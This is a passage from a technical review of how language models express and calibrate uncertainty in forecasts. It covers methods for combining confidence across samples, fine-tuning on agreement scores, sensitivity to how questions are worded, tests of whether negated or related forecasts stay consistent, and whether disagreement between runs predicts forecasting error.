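One way to combine them is to add up the confidence behind the most common answer and divide by the total. Hobelsberger and colleagues use this formula for *M* samples, where *C<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence stated with sample *i*:

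combined confidence = (sum of *C<sub>i</sub>* over samples that give the majority answer) / (sum of *C<sub>i</sub>* over all *M* samples)

Suppose three sampled answers are Saturn, with confidences of 90, 80 and 70, one is Jupiter, with 95, and one is Uranus, with 40. The combined confidence in Saturn is its share of the total, 240/375, or 64%. Averaging the three Saturn confidences would give 80%, but that ignores the other two answers.

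A weakness of the formula is that it gives 100% when all five samples name Saturn, even if each states a confidence of only 20. If the model always states the same number, the result is just the agreement score. Llama 3.2 3B stated nearly the same number every time on mathematics, where the formula raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.74. Its average confidence there fell from 98.8% to 47%, while its accuracy was 78%, so it went from overconfident to underconfident. The formula also raised AUROC on reading questions, from 0.57 to 0.75, but it did not help on trivia or yes-or-no questions, where single stated confidences had been more informative.

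Stated confidence can also help choose an answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weighting the votes of 16 samples by their stated confidence beat a plain majority vote with GPT-4.1-nano. This works if confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, even when all the numbers are too high. But averaging stated confidence with agreement among samples improved most scores for the DeepSeek model and worsened most for Sonnet, and all the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

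### Training a model to state its agreement score

Some researchers do the sampling only during training. Steyvers and colleagues used this procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question at temperature 1.
2. Find the most common answer and its agreement score.
3. Look up how often the most common answer was right among all questions with that score. On one set of academic questions, for example, a score of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
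4. Add a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, so that the model does not learn just a few fixed values.
5. Fine-tune the model to give the most common answer together with the resulting confidence, in one response.

Perfect agreement was by far the most common score, so they dropped many of those questions to make low-agreement questions a large enough share of the data. They filtered the test questions from the three training subjects in the same way, which made those questions unusually hard and the initial calibration errors unusually large. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on all three subjects together.

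| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

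The ranking of answers improved on all six sets, including the three new to the model, though calibration got worse on misconceptions. When the researchers skipped step 3 and trained on raw agreement scores, AUROC hardly changed but the calibration error was 0.27 higher, because the agreement scores were overconfident.

A model trained to state its confidence as a number got no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not improve the stated numbers. Training on both tasks improved the stated numbers further, to an AUROC of 0.79 in medicine. Steyvers and colleagues did not test event probabilities, and these results give little reason to assume that training on factual answers would improve a model's estimates of those probabilities.

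Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a similar method on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and at first it failed. He registered the procedure and success criteria in advance. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by the number that were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. After training, the AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

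The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence. On 963 of the 1,107 remaining questions, all ten samples were right and the target was 95%. A model can fit such data almost perfectly by always stating 95%, and this one stated 95% on 98% of new questions. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 on which no sample was right, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice with the format.

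| | Steyvers and colleagues | Cacioli, as registered | Cacioli, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target confidence | Accuracy at that level of agreement | Number of right samples | Number of right samples |
| Questions used | Balanced toward lower agreement | Only those with a right majority answer | All |
| AUROC on new trivia, before and after | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.77 |

The trivia result for Steyvers and colleagues in this table comes from training on trivia alone. Their training data included wrong majority answers, which Cacioli's filter excluded.

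The revised version is still a limited success. Cacioli devised it after seeing the first result and ran it once, on one model. That model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the questions where it gave 5% and 77% of those where it gave 95%. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%.

The two studies' targets also differ when a model repeats a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues give ten identical wrong answers the same target as ten identical right ones. Cacioli checks each sample against an answer key and gives the wrong ones a target of 5%, so his model could learn to recognize errors that it repeats. He compares its AUROC with 0.999 for ten samples, but that figure also depends on counting right answers, which a user without the answer key could not do.

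Developers who have an answer key can skip the agreement score. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. As with the Brier score, the model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and stating 0.95 earns 0.24. Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 with almost no change in accuracy. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. The Brier score of the stated confidence fell to 0.166. Always stating the model's average accuracy of 36% would have scored 0.23, so the model had learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones, not just to lower all its numbers.

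### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open Metaculus questions. They then gave each model the market's probability and a sum of money and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of yes and the market price implies 20%. Yes is underpriced, so the model should bet on it even though no is more likely. To maximize its expected money, the model should bet everything. To maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which penalizes heavy losses, it should bet (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 12.5% of its money.

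The models often bet against the direction their own probabilities implied. No model's bets matched that direction more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models were inconsistent more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models would have come closer to the best amount by betting nothing.

Run-to-run variance could explain some of this. If a model's estimates average 21% with a spread of 4 points and the market is at 20%, about 40% of its estimates will fall on the other side of the price. But random variation alone would still leave at least half the bets on the right side, so the GPT models' results suggest a systematic cause. The models may have bet on the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. The prompt may also have confused them by describing the market as fair, which could imply that no bet was worth making. Finally, the models stated their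 probabilities before seeing the market's, and seeing those might reasonably have changed their estimates.

The bets were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 85% to 90% between their directions under the two goals. The models therefore followed some consistent rule, but not the one their stated probabilities implied.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer factual questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In the four models that answered without reasoning first, numerical confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, typically by 0.20 in AUROC. The four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well. In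 Gemma 4, altering internal activity associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

The two results are compatible because deciding whether to stand by an answer requires only a judgment about that answer, while betting well requires comparing a probability with a price. Kumaran's result also means that a model can act consistently on its stated confidence even when that confidence predicts correctness poorly. For the models without reasoning, numerical confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68.

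## How rewording the question changes the probability

Suppose a user asks a model "Will the bridge open by the end of June?" and gets 40%, then asks "What is the chance that the bridge is open before July 1?" and gets 50%. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, which averaging several runs of each wording reduces. The rest is an effect of the wording. This effect remains even if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, because *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* points out that a tiny change in the prompt can still change the probabilities of everything that follows.

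### Shifts in every forecast and reactions to one question

A new wording can raise every forecast, or it can change the forecast for only one question. The table gives invented averages over many runs.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Change in points | Change beyond the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | +25 | +15 |
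| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −5 | −15 |

Wording B raises forecasts by 10 points on average. This shift is a bias that carries no information about any particular event, since the same wording would also raise the forecast for a coin toss. Only the values in the last column differ between questions, so only they could signal doubt about a particular event.

The ordinary spread mixes the two effects. Across the two wordings, the standard deviation is 12.5 points for question 3, 5 for questions 1 and 2, and 2.5 for question 4. Question 4 therefore looks the most stable, although its shift differed from the average as much as question 3's did. Subtracting the average shift of 10 points from every forecast under wording B changes the standard deviation to 7.5 points for questions 3 and 4 and zero for the others. A user with only one question cannot make this correction, because it requires trying the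 same wordings on many questions.

The apparent effect of a rewording also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Suppose a rewording multiplies the odds of every event by 1.5. That would move a forecast of 50% to 60%, but one of 5% to only 7.3%. The shift in log-odds is the same for both questions, but in probabilities the model seems to react much more strongly to the first. A rewording could not add 10 points to every forecast, because a forecast of 95% would then exceed 100%.

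A question-specific reaction may also reflect doubt about what the question means. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models news articles rather than reworded questions, but one of their cases shows the problem. The question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic program and correctly answered yes. With news, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered no. Spelling out the name in the question could change the forecast just as much, even though the chance of applications opening in March would be the same.

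### Forecasts under dozens of prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and the others added an instruction. The models could not search, and each answered each question once per prompt at temperature zero. The last column shows the estimated change in Brier score from the control, so negative numbers are improvements.

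| Instruction | Mean forecast | Average distance from 50%, in points | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45.3% | 13.4 | |
| Repeat the question first | 44.6% | 13.8 | −0.006 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Think in frequencies | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 |
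| Propose, evaluate and select | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 |

The wording of the prompt shifted forecasts systematically, with means ranging from 42.7% to 47.9% across all 38 prompts. The range was wider in a second experiment with longer prompts and two additional models. Forecasts averaged 38.4% with a prompt that combined base rates and frequencies, and 50% with a prompt by experienced human forecasters that asked for odds. Some instructions also pushed forecasts further from 50% in both directions. This is also a general effect of the prompt, but it would widen the spread more on some questions than on others.

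The effect of a prompt change also seems to depend on the question. Telling the models to repeat the question first lowered the mean forecast by less than one percentage point, but the change in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.097 across questions and models. Moving a 50% forecast by 10 points changes its score by about that much, so some forecasts must have moved considerably, in directions that largely canceled out. Each prompt was run only once, so part of this variation could be run-to-run variance, which temperature zero does not eliminate.

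No wording reliably improved accuracy. In the preregistered main analysis, the only clear effects were the two harmful ones at the bottom of the table. A simpler analysis found small improvements from base rates, frequencies and an instruction to step back from the question, but it treated four models' forecasts on the same question as independent evidence. The second experiment combined the more promising instructions and added prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. None of the 18 new prompts clearly beat the control, and the one that asked for odds was worse by 0.023.

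The standard error of each estimate was about 0.0055, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 0.01. Its models also date from 2024. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarizes research on political and survey questions in which larger models were less sensitive to paraphrasing, though all were still affected by it. Newer forecasting models may therefore be less sensitive to rewording than the 2024 models were.

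Rewording a question can change individual forecasts without changing their overall accuracy. *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a system that predicts numerical series such as air pollution, reports that paraphrasing the descriptions given to the system's forecasting component changed the mean squared error by at most 0.002. The individual predictions may have hardly moved, or many may have moved, with the improvements offsetting the losses.

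### Splitting the variance between and within paraphrases

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use rewording to measure a model's uncertainty about factual questions. Their method works as follows:

1. Write several paraphrases of a question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"
2. Sample one or more answers to each paraphrase.
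3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. Calculate the variance of all the answers and split it in two:

total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance of the paraphrase averages

Forecasts are already numbers, so they do not need step 3. Suppose a model makes two forecasts for each of three paraphrases of a question, giving 0.30 and 0.34 for the first, 0.40 and 0.44 for the second, and 0.50 and 0.54 for the third. The variance within each pair is 0.0004. The pair averages are 0.32, 0.42 and 0.52, with a variance of 0.0067, so differences between paraphrases account for about 94% of the total variance.

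Cox and colleagues report that paraphrasing improves "calibration", by which they mean AUROC. The table compares 12 samples of one paraphrase with two samples of each of six paraphrases, using total variance as the measure of uncertainty.

| Model | Questions | One paraphrase | Six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Trivia | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Search queries | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2, base | Trivia | 0.875 | 0.881 |
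| Llama 2, base | Search queries | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2, chat | Trivia | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2, chat | Search queries | 0.681 | 0.731 |

The chat version of Llama 2, which developers had trained further on human preferences, gained four to five points, while the base version gained almost nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that such training makes agreement among samples less informative. Rewording seems to restore some of the lost variety. Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied, but it reduced accuracy, which paraphrasing did not. These models are several generations old, though, and the questions were factual.

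Cox and colleagues call variance between paraphrases epistemic and variance within a paraphrase aleatoric, but these names are harder to defend. Suppose a model answers at random when asked who succeeded Balfour, however the question is worded. Nearly all its uncertainty would count as aleatoric, although looking up the answer would remove it. A wording that raises every forecast by 10 points would also add "epistemic" variance to every question, even one about a fair coin.

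The two parts did not behave like different kinds of uncertainty in the experiments either. With GPT-3.5 on trivia, with four paraphrases of each question and three samples of each paraphrase, variance between paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.870, and variance between samples of the same paraphrase had an AUROC of 0.869.

The size of the "epistemic" part also depends on the number of samples, because averages of a few random answers differ even if the wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues give the share of the total variance that this noise produces as about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples per paraphrase. With two samples, a model that ignored wording would still have about half its variance between paraphrases. The measured share for the Llama models was 53% to 55%, so most of it could have been sampling noise. With six samples of each of two paraphrases, the share was 26% to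 38%, compared with the 17% expected from noise alone, which is better evidence of a real effect.

### Confidence measures under different instructions

Rewording can also change how confident a model appears even when its answer stays the same. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence measures on 11 models, keeping each question the same but wording the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each measure, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across the versions that produced the same answer. The table shows results for four of the measures on science questions and on questions about less well-known facts.

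| Measure | Spread in points, science | Spread in points, facts | AUROC, science | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 6 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | 5 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 11 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Stated confidence was the steadiest of these four and the worst at finding errors. A model that always states 95% would have a spread of zero however the question was worded, and Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence also changed little between answers with different meanings. A modified form of token probability was steady too, with a spread of 1 to 2 points, but was better at finding errors, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.86.

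The test deliberately excludes cases in which new instructions changed the answer, where wording presumably mattered most. It also excludes agreement scores, so it cannot show whether rewording changes them.

### A question and its negation

The probabilities for "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail to pass?" must add up to 1, which makes negation a stricter test than paraphrasing. If a model adds 5 percentage points to the probability of whatever event the question names, its answers to two paraphrases will both be 5 points too high and will agree perfectly, but its answers to the question and its negation will add up to 1.10. The average excess over many such pairs shows the systematic shift before any of the events resolve.

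The negated question needs careful wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that a form such as "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. A gap between the forecasts for the original and negated questions may then come from this phrasing rather than from a general tendency to say yes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.10 and will have to pay out exactly $1. Their measure uses a market in which moving an event's price from *F* to *p* earns ln *p* − ln *F* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *F*) if it does not. With forecasts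 of *a* for the event and *b* for its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

*V* = −2 ln[ √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) ]

If *b* = 1 − *a*, the expression in brackets is *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1, so the profit is zero. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the logarithms put more weight on errors near 0 and 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of negation pairs and 56% of paraphrase pairs based on questions from forecasting sites.

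Paleka and colleagues then compared about a dozen forecasters to see whether the less consistent ones also had worse Brier scores. The table shows the correlations for some of their ten checks. The conditional check tests whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
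|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Less consistent forecasters generally made larger forecasting errors, but the checks closest to simple rewording did not reliably predict error. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check tended to have slightly better Brier scores. Better models may also be more consistent and more accurate for unrelated reasons. Error rates on a general academic test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two question sets.

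Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's next daily return falling within a certain range, and computed the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against all 14 forecasts together. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy.

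Both studies correlate forecasters' averages, which could produce a correlation even if each forecaster's errors were no larger on the questions where its answers contradict each other. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy on a single question, since a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

### Inconsistency that repeated runs miss

Repeated runs can agree almost perfectly while related forecasts contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar ran each prompt five times with GPT-OSS-120B, and 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs. Averaging the runs therefore made the forecasts only slightly more coherent. In one set, the model gave two neighboring ranges of returns probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, which sum to 0.78, but gave the combined range 0.82.

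Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the guaranteed profit, and some other remarks increased it about tenfold. A user's uninformed guess of 70% was one of the most harmful. If such a remark pulls the probabilities of several mutually exclusive events towards 70%, they will add up to far more than 1, so a systematic shift can produce incoherence on every question.

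Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the problem. If the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave probabilities for all of an event's possible outcomes together, that may explain why the paper reports excellent consistency for most of them. A user who asks each question in a separate conversation does not get this benefit.

A model can contradict itself even when it can search for evidence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it questions and their negations separately. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the mean squared difference between their sum and 1 was 0.047, equivalent to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduced violations of this and similar rules about what probabilities should add up to by only 42%. Since averaging removes most run-to-run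 variance, much of the inconsistency had another cause.

Detecting a contradiction between two forecasts does not show which one is wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the right probabilities are 40% and 30%, this correction makes the first forecast wrong. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from adjusting forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their contradictions.

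Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and then revise them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs of the original question and 2.8% for adjusting the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Without the reasoning, the small model's improvement fell to 2.7%, so the contradictory numbers alone apparently did little to help it decide which forecast to trust.

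### Varying the prompt on purpose

"Opinion fuzzing" is a proposed method of asking the same question in many ways. A user would send perhaps 20 wordings to several models, ask each model to answer in different roles, such as skeptic or policy analyst, and study the pattern of the answers as well as their average. In one version, a language model plans the queries, starting with a broad sample and then using most of the remaining queries to investigate surprising differences.

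The proposal illustrates this with an invented analysis of whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single query gives 65%. Asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 points, and GPT-5 gives about 45% in the role of a policy analyst. The user ends up with a range of 55% to 65%. Because these numbers are invented, they are not evidence that the method works.

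The example also shows that such a spread is hard to interpret. A target can be achievable without being likely, so asking whether it is achievable is a different question from asking whether it will be met. Roles raise a similar difficulty. If the model plays a skeptic and an enthusiast well, their estimates should differ even for an event whose probability is well known. The user chooses the wordings and roles, and more extreme choices will widen the spread.

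Varying the wording, role and model on one question, such as whether a country will reach 500 gigawatts of solar capacity, could show that a phrase moves the estimate by 12 points, but not whether it would move every other forecast as much. A user could find out by trying the same wordings, roles and models on many questions. Subtracting their average effects from the solar estimates would leave the differences specific to that question, plus the variation between runs. Those differences could still reflect ambiguity, such as whether the 500 gigawatts include rooftop panels, rather than doubt about how much capacity the country will build.

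## Whether spread predicts error on resolved forecasts

Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison of spread with error on yes-or-no events. They tested seven language models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket, all of which resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each model and each of three uncertainty measures, they sorted the questions from least to most uncertain and plotted the Brier score along that order.

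The curves of error against the models' stated confidence were noisy, and more confident forecasts did not generally score better. The variance of repeated forecasts was more informative. Error tended to rise with variance but leveled off among the questions with the most variance. The steadiest curves came from the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small separate model that Dai and colleagues trained to predict a variance for each question.

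Across a broad mix of questions, forecasts that vary more between runs tend to have larger errors. The exact shape of the curves is less certain, because each plotted point averages 300 neighboring questions and a curve therefore contains only about five separate groups. The variance for Claude Sonnet 4 is also based on three runs per question, compared with ten for the other models, and with only three runs, two questions are often ranked in the wrong order.

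The flattening may occur because calibrated forecasts near the middle of the range have similar expected errors. A calibrated forecast of 0.35 has an expected Brier score of 0.23, and one of 0.50 has an expected score of 0.25. Once the variance has separated middling forecasts from extreme ones, there is little difference in expected error left to predict.

Some of the rise could also come from how the Brier score is calculated. Averaging ten forecasts lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. Single runs score worse than their average by exactly the variance of the runs, so that variance was probably about 0.015 on a typical question, a spread of 12 percentage points. If the plotted scores belong to single forecasts, they include this variance, which is largest on the high-spread questions and so makes the curve rise more steeply.

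### How the calibrator learns a width

The calibrator is a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. It reads a question and another model's probability for it, and returns a distribution over the event's probability. Its training works as follows:

1. The calibrator outputs five Beta distributions and a weight for each. The combined distribution can have several peaks, which suits questions on which people split between, say, 10% and 80%.
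2. The mean of the combined distribution, *m*, becomes the revised forecast. The calibrator incurs a penalty of −ln *m* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *m*) if it did not. This penalty depends only on the mean, so it teaches nothing about the width.
3. A second penalty grows with the mismatch between the distribution and a histogram of human forecasts on the same question. A wide histogram pushes the calibrator towards a wide distribution.
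4. Training reduces the sum of the two penalties over 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025.

For a new question, the calibrator's variance is a guess at how widely human estimates would vary. The guess is based only on the question and one number, not on human forecasts or repeated runs.

Only some of the histograms measure disagreement between people. Metaculus provides individual forecasters' probabilities. Polymarket provides only prices, so Dai and colleagues counted how often the price stood at each level while the market was open. If news moved a price from 0.30 to 0.70, the histogram is wide even if traders always agreed. Polymarket supplied 58% of the training questions, so the learned width reflects price movements at least as much as disagreement.

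Revising the forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 with Claude's probabilities as input, compared with 0.129 for the standard correction fitted to earlier outcomes. Human forecasts contributed only part of this improvement, since a calibrator trained on outcomes alone scored 0.128. With Claude's forecasts, the human data also did little to bring the predicted distributions closer to the human histograms. It reduced the mismatch, where zero is a perfect fit, from 9.0 to 8.8, a change smaller than the variation between training runs. The reduction was clearer for Qwen3-32B, from 11.1 to 9.4.

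### The mean forecast inside the variance

The calibrator's steady curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the variance of a Beta distribution contains the mean. A Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution with mean *m* has

variance = *m*(1 − *m*)/(*α* + *β* + 1)

The numerator is also the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast of *m*. The sum *α* + *β* acts like a number of past observations, so a larger sum means more evidence. The table shows three distributions, each with a sum of 24.

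| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.2, 22.8) | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Beta(4.8, 19.2) | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| Beta(12, 12) | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

Sorting these forecasts by variance also sorts them by expected error, even though they all rest on the same amount of evidence. If a calibrator gave every question the same sum, its curve of error against variance would rise steadily, but the variance would add no information beyond the mean forecast.

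To prevent extreme predictions, Dai and colleagues required *α* and *β* to exceed 1 in each of the five distributions. This strengthens the link, because a single distribution with a mean of 0.05 then cannot have a standard deviation above 0.048, while one with a mean of 0.50 can reach 0.29. The calibrator can exceed this limit only by mixing distributions with different means.

Dai and colleagues do not compare questions with equal mean forecasts, or compare the calibrator's variance with a ranking by *m*(1 − *m*). The calibrated forecasts based on Claude's had a calibration error of only 0.027, so their scores should rise with *m*(1 − *m*) regardless of what the width adds. A better test would be to check whether *α* + *β* predicts error among questions with the same mean.

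The formula may also explain part of the calibrator's advantage over stated confidence. A model can state high confidence in a forecast of 0.50, which will still have a Brier score of 0.25. Stated confidence has no built-in connection to *m*(1 − *m*), so a plot against the Brier score puts it at a disadvantage. The variance of repeated runs falls between the calibrator and stated confidence, since it follows the mean only loosely, in an inverted U.

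### Stated confidence on soccer matches

Stated confidence did predict error in another setting. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models on all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before each match began. The models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and an overall confidence from 0 to 1. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of one-third for each outcome scores 0.67.

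Models use confidence scales differently, so the researchers ranked confidence separately for each model and set of test conditions. From the least to the most confident group, the mean Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of matches in which the outcome forecast as most likely occurred rose from 50% to 73%.

The probabilities could account for this. A calibrated forecast of 40%, 30% and 30% has an expected score of 0.66, while one of 70%, 20% and 10% has an expected score of 0.46. If models state more confidence when one team is a strong favorite, their confidence repeats information already in the probabilities. Schröder and colleagues do not compare matches with similar probabilities, so their result shows that stated confidence can rank forecasts, but not that it adds information beyond the probabilities.

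The tournament offered little disagreement between models to study. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on the typical model by only 0.0047, which corresponds to a spread of about 4 points on each outcome. The study also collected only one forecast from each model under each set of conditions, so it does not measure run-to-run variance.

### Seven prompts forecasting asset prices

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) compared spread with both the forecaster's errors and those of a simple baseline, using forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform. The platform's "council" consists of seven prompts, each describing a different way of analyzing investments, such as looking for weak balance sheets or following economic cycles. All seven ran on versions of Google's Gemini. Three prompts had two variants each, which Ramdowar averaged first so that all seven prompts counted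 equally.

The council predicted the percentage change in price of 232 assets, mostly shares, over about three months. It made these predictions in four batches between April and July 2026, giving 928 forecasts with known outcomes. Ramdowar measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the seven predictions, sorted each batch into quarters by disagreement, and compared the council's average error with the error from predicting no price change. Volatility in the table is how much each asset's price had moved over its previous 60 daily returns, scaled to the length of the forecast. All figures are in percentage points.

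| Disagreement | Past volatility | Council's error | No-change error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 14.31 | 10.31 | 9.89 | +0.41 |
| Second quarter | 16.91 | 13.14 | 13.09 | +0.05 |
| Third quarter | 21.21 | 16.10 | 15.81 | +0.29 |
| Highest quarter | 30.03 | 21.05 | 21.15 | −0.10 |

The council's error doubles from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, but so does the error of the no-change forecast, which doesn't use the council's opinions. The prompts disagreed most about assets whose prices then moved a lot, and any forecast would have done badly on those. Relative to the no-change forecast, the council did 0.52 points better in the highest quarter than in the lowest, with a 95% interval from 1.74 points better to 0.69 points worse.

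Past volatility explains much of the pattern. Its rank correlation with disagreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 across the four batches. In a regression that included both, volatility strongly predicted the size of the error, while the estimated effect of disagreement was close to zero. When Ramdowar compared assets with similar volatility, those with more disagreement had errors that were 1.02 points smaller on average, but the interval ran from 3.99 points smaller to 1.79 points larger.

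Volatility was also better than disagreement at identifying forecasts with small errors. Keeping the quarter of assets with the least disagreement reduced the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points, while keeping the quarter with the lowest volatility reduced it to 7.97. This advantage depends heavily on the first batch, without which the two rules differ by only 0.02 points. Neither rule identified cases where the council had special skill. On the low-volatility assets, the no-change forecast had an error of 8.00, almost the same as the council's 7.97.

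Dividing disagreement by volatility to remove the effect of difficulty made it a worse predictor of error. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest ratio had an average error of 18.45 points, above the average for all forecasts, because dividing by a large volatility gives the most volatile assets low ratios.

### How far the asset result reaches

The council showed little forecasting skill. Its average error of 15.15 points was no better than the 14.99 of the no-change forecast, and its predictions barely correlated with the outcomes (0.027). Its predictions were also small, with a median size of 3.16 points, while actual changes ranged from −52 to +206. The council's error can never differ from the no-change error by more than the size of its prediction. If it predicts +3% and the price rises 20%, for example, its error is 17 points and the no-change error is 20. The study therefore shows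 convincingly that the doubling of the error came from the assets, but it could easily have missed a modest link between agreement and skill, which might appear in a council that forecast well.

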